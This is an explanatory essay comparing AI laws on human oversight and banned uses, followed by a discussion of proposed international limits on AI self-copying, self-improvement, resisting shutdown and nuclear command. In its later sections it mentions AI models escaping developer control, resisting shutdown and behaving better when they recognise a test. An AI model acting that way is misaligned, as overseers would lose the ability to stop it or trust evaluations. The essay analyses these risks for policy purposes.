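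The attorney general revised the draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules on human review were still more prescriptive than the law. Crenshaw also criticised a new presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it.

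Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. If software and an official independently get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, they will agree 82% of the time. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the official independently reviewed substantial information. The company usually has the best evidence of how its staff decide, so it makes sense to ask the company for it. The presumption also triggers only a notice and a possible review, so applying it by mistake does little harm.

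Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Intent may therefore matter there too for a while, although the law does not require it.

California's new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 but apply to fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only decisions made without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who meets this test, much as it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, it must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human.

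The United Kingdom has also moved towards review after the decision. Its law used to resemble Article 22, but since February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most fully automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

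Review on request has an advantage over checking every decision because people know their own circumstances and are more likely to appeal when the software has made a mistake. If 30% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer's break-even ratio is about 2.3, compared with 19 for someone who checks every output of software with a 5% error rate. The doctors in the dermatology study achieved a ratio of a little over three.

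The disadvantage is that many people never appeal, and those who do may win too late. A tenant whose appeal succeeds after three months may find somebody else living in the flat. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, so this kind of review does not catch loans that software should have refused.

In the earlier example, a hospital's software rejected 260 job applicants without anyone reading their applications. EU data protection law would probably forbid this. UK law would usually allow it if the hospital offered the required safeguards. Colorado law would require the hospital to inform the applicants and, where reasonable, review their cases on request. If 26 applicants asked and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about two hours, compared with almost 22 hours for all 260. The Texas AI law would not require any review.

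### Illinois: a ban tied to a profession

Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has forbidden companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and may adopt a treatment plan drafted by AI after reviewing and approving it. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

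Illinois's rule is easier to apply than a ban on harmful manipulation because the state already licenses therapists. An inspector who finds an app that advertises "AI therapy" only has to ask which licensed person conducts it, and nobody has to prove that a user suffered harm.

The difficult cases are products that are not marketed as therapy. Many people describe their panic attacks to general chatbots, and the Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. If a company renamed its AI therapist a "wellness companion", the regulator would have to judge what the product does.

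Colorado chose a milder rule. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a 2026 law, also due to start in January 2027, that forbids presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. A chatbot may therefore discuss depression, as long as its operator does not present it as a psychologist. The law also requires operators to have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

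The Illinois ban may also keep out products that help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it does not show that the two are equally good. But many people would otherwise be on a waiting list, and for them a rule allowing tested products under a clinician's supervision might be better than a ban.

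Illinois and the EU also take opposite approaches to emotion recognition. The EU bans it at work and in education but makes an exception for medical purposes. Illinois forbids it in therapy, but its therapy law does not stop employers from using it on staff.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's human oversight duty is due to begin. It requires companies to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" systems, which include some used in healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. The Act has no list of banned uses comparable to Article 5.

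South Korea's penalties are small. A company that neglects supervision can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct this. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Bad publicity would cost a large bank far more. South Korea could still provide the first evidence of how companies respond to a general oversight duty, if its government publishes what inspectors find.

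China has regulated facial recognition in detail since June 2025. An organisation may use it only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary. If it relies on people's consent, it must get that consent separately. It may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. If a block of flats opens its doors by scanning faces, for example, residents who refuse must have another convenient way in, such as a key card. Cameras that recognise faces are forbidden in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.

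Chinese rules require facial recognition equipment in public places to be necessary for public security and to have a visible sign. This almost reverses the priorities of Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act, which restricts the police and leaves shops to data protection law. A Chinese shop that wants to recognise returning customers has a weak case because its purpose is not public security. The rules protect people much better from companies and landlords than from the state, which can cite public security as its reason.

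### The Council of Europe and Brazil

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that studies live facial recognition and decides to keep it has met this requirement. The weak wording probably made it easier for countries with very different laws, including the United States and the United Kingdom, to sign.

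Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 follows the EU much more closely. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it. The Senate's text would ban harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by the state, some crime prediction and most live facial recognition in public. It also included a ban on AI that enables the production of child sexual abuse material, two years before the EU's ban took effect. High-risk systems would need human supervision, and people could ask for a human to review a decision.

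### Similar harms, different methods

| Law | Main trigger | When must a human be involved? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use, and for some bans its effect | Before or during use of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Texas | Intent | No general requirement | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day |
| Illinois | Profession | Before a therapist adopts an AI treatment plan | $10,000 per violation |
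| Colorado | Effect on a person | After the decision, on request | $20,000 per violation |
| South Korea | Use | During use of high-impact systems | 30 million won |
| China (facial recognition) | Use | No general requirement, but people must have an alternative | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, under data protection law |
| United Kingdom | Effect on a person | After the decision, on request | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
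| Council of Europe | Each state decides | Each state decides | None for companies |
| Brazil (Senate bill) | Use, and for some bans its effect | During use of high-risk systems, and afterwards on request | 2% of turnover, up to R$50 million per violation |

The penalties are hard to compare, partly because the total may depend on how courts count violations. A Colorado company that wrongly denied reviews to 1,000 people could owe up to $20 million if a court counted each person as a separate violation.

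The laws agree most about a few harms. The EU, Texas and Brazil's Senate all chose to ban social scoring by the state and AI made to produce child sexual abuse material. The EU, Texas and Colorado have rules that can apply to chatbots that encourage self-harm. Texas copied much of the EU's wording for its ban on social scoring, so its ban is not entirely independent evidence that such scoring deserves one. Still, Texas legislators kept this ban while rejecting most of the EU's approach.

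Governments agree much less about who should bear the burden of unintended harm. Under an intent test, the people affected bear it, because the company has broken no rule. The EU's bans and Colorado's first law put more of it on companies, which must anticipate what their systems will do. Companies can usually test a product better than its users can, which favours the EU's approach for serious and foreseeable harm. This argument is weaker for a small firm that cannot examine the model it depends on.

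Legislators also disagree about when a person should step in, and most of these laws are too new to have produced much evidence. Colorado may provide some from January 2028, when its attorney general must start reporting to legislators each year on how many cases the office has brought, how many companies it gave time to correct a violation, and how many failed to do so.

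## Should there be international limits on what AI may do without humans?

The AI Act's bans cover what people do with AI, such as running live facial recognition on a crowd or selling a nudifier app. Newer proposals would forbid AI systems from doing certain things by themselves, or even from being able to do them. The most common proposed bans are on copying themselves without permission, improving themselves without human direction, resisting shutdown and commanding nuclear weapons.

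The AI Act treats some of these as risks to manage. Recital 110 mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. But the Act doesn't bind a laboratory in California or Beijing that offers nothing in Europe, and it excludes military systems. A model that escaped its developer's control could do harm in any country, which is the main argument for an international agreement.

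### The Global Call and the Manchester Compact

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, later took the idea to governments. It began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, according to its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed the call.

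The campaign asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It gives examples but leaves the choice of limits to governments. This probably helped it attract so many signatories, but it also means that signing does not commit anyone to a particular ban. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

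On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
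- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These guardrails are standards rather than bright lines, despite the talk of a line in the sand. The first would also be very hard to meet. In a letter to Burnham quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, states that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Read literally, the first guardrail would therefore rule out the most advanced models already on sale. Governments are more likely to treat it as a duty to try. The guardrails on incident reports and outside checks are more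 modest, but a government could start enforcing them next year.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

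The final text asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

Because all 128 parties must agree, any opponent can also block a binding text at the end of the two years. Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get clearer rules, but the countries that make most of the weapons probably would not join.

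Governments have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined none of these commitments, and none is a treaty.

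The American promise is stronger than the statement by Biden and Xi because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the decision. Under the statement, software could assess whether missiles are approaching and recommend a response, as long as a leader makes the decision. A leader with only a few minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust that assessment.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly treated a computer warning of five American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Like the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, he knew something that wasn't factored into the system's output. One success doesn't show how often officers would be right, but a single wrong launch would do enough harm to justify keeping a person who might prevent it.

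### What makes a limit workable?

A limit on AI behaviour needs a measurable definition, a way to verify compliance and a consequence for crossing it. The consequence has to fall on people, so a rule such as "No AI may copy itself" must be written as a duty on developers to prevent copying and to report it if it happens.

| Proposed limit | What inspectors could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
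| No copying without permission | Whether copies of the model exist on computers its developer did not approve | Finding copies outside the developer's own network |
| No resisting shutdown | Whether the model obeys shutdown commands in tests | The model may recognise a test and behave better in it |
| No command of nuclear weapons | Whether a launch needs a human action | States keep their launch systems secret |
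| No self-improvement without human direction | Unclear until governments define "direction" | Separating it from ordinary AI research |

Forbidding an ability is stricter than forbidding an act. An authority can test for an ability before a model's release, but it usually learns of an act only after it happens. However, a model that can rent a server, move files and install software has most of the skills it needs to copy itself, and companies pay for those skills. Banning the ability to self-copy might therefore outlaw useful programming agents. It is more practical to forbid the act of self-copying and require developers to test for the ability and contain it.

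Verification also matters more for some limits than for others. Outsiders can hardly inspect nuclear launch software, but states have a reason to comply even without inspections, because no government wants a programming error to start a war that would destroy its own country. But an AI company may gain a great deal by letting its models improve their successors faster than a rival's models do, so a limit on that practice would depend more on verification.

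### Testing the rule against self-improvement

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of Burnham's call, defines AI R&D automation as delegating AI research to AI systems. It distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, which usually means automating the whole process so that each generation of AI builds the next without human intervention. According to the institute, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

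AI systems already do much of the work in between. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the institute's letter, adds figures from OpenAI. Each OpenAI researcher now directs an average of almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours.

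At the start of the year, a researcher who did nothing but check agents could have spent two hours reviewing each hour of the agents' work, but now would have about ten minutes. Whether that much review still counts as human direction depends on what "human direction" means.

| Possible rule | Do leading companies already comply? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts each project | Probably | One instruction could set off months of unsupervised research |
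| People set priorities and judge results | Broadly | Someone who accepts every suggestion would still count |
| A person approves every experiment | Almost certainly not | Reviewers would soon approve experiments without reading them |
| AI leads no more than a fixed share of research | Depends on the share | Companies could count "leading" differently |
| A new model must wait before working on its successors | Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days | Slows self-improvement without guaranteeing human direction |

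The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop rules for self-improving AI, found broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like". Thirty-five Chinese researchers have suggested one way to make the question more precise by describing five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). A treaty could forbid the highest levels, but only if inspectors could tell which level a company's AI had reached.

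A limit set at full automation would be simplest, since a company would comply as long as people did some of the work, but it could take effect too late. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation. METR also found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic's 26% figure has a different weakness, which is that it rests on ratings by the company's own models. A legal threshold would need a measure that outsiders can reproduce.

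Outside verification has begun, but only when companies invite it. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data on its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, summarised METR's findings in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December 2026. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

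Anthropic removed confidential details from the published report and refused to give them to the committee. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, but argued that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against sharing them with a government inspector who is bound to secrecy.

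No international rule yet sets a consequence for AI that improves itself without human direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants national law to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve its successors. Anthropic itself has promised only 14 days, though it is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

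A waiting period does better on the three tests than the original rule. Everyone can count days, an evaluator inside the company can check which model the research agents are using, and a regulator can fine a company that starts early. But a waiting period may still achieve too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add between 12 and 18 months, which is long enough for serious testing.

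Even a long wait helps only if somebody tests the model during it and can extend it when the results are bad, because a fixed wait would only delay the problem.

### What arms control suggests

The history of arms control suggests that diplomats could agree on a narrow limit, even if sceptics are right to doubt that they could agree on terms such as "human direction". In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could estimate the size of a test from a distance, though they argued for years about how accurate the estimates were. A waiting period would address only some of the dangers of self-improvement, just as the test limit addressed only some of the dangers of nuclear weapons.

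Secret cheating is a harder problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a vast secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, stationing American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies is similar. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, long after those inspections ended, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile.

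AI research is harder to inspect than missile production because the same chips can be used to serve customers or to train a successor model. Inspectors would need to know what the computers are doing as well as where they are. The largest data centres are difficult to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, so verification is plausible for a few leading companies. It is much less plausible for a small group whose methods need less computing power.

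Critics also point out that rivals may refuse to sign. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The treaty still led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they feared Russia. Countries may therefore abandon a limit that a threatening neighbour has not accepted. Self-improving AI may put countries under similar pressure. Amodei rejects a pause for this kind of reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he supports coordinating with China on safety.

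Which countries sign an international agreement matters more than how many do. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two would cover most of the problem, while one among 100 other countries would cover very little. Neither government could easily punish the other for breaking a US-China agreement, except by resuming its own programme. That threat works only if both governments fear an uncontrolled race more than they fear losing one.

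The last objection is that the capabilities will arrive before the rule. Some bans have come in time. In 1995, the forum now discussing autonomous weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Other bans came late and still worked fairly well. States banned chemical weapons only after building huge stockpiles, but inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared ones had been destroyed.

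A government cannot destroy knowledge of how to automate research in the same way, and anyone who obtains a model can copy it. A late rule would still have some use, because governments could stop a company from running thousands of research agents in a large data centre. But if models keep improving at twice the earlier rate, two years of drafting, the time allowed in Geneva, would bring as much progress as four years did before. That favours starting with a short agreement between the few countries that host the leading companies, covering waiting periods and inspections, and defining human control later.
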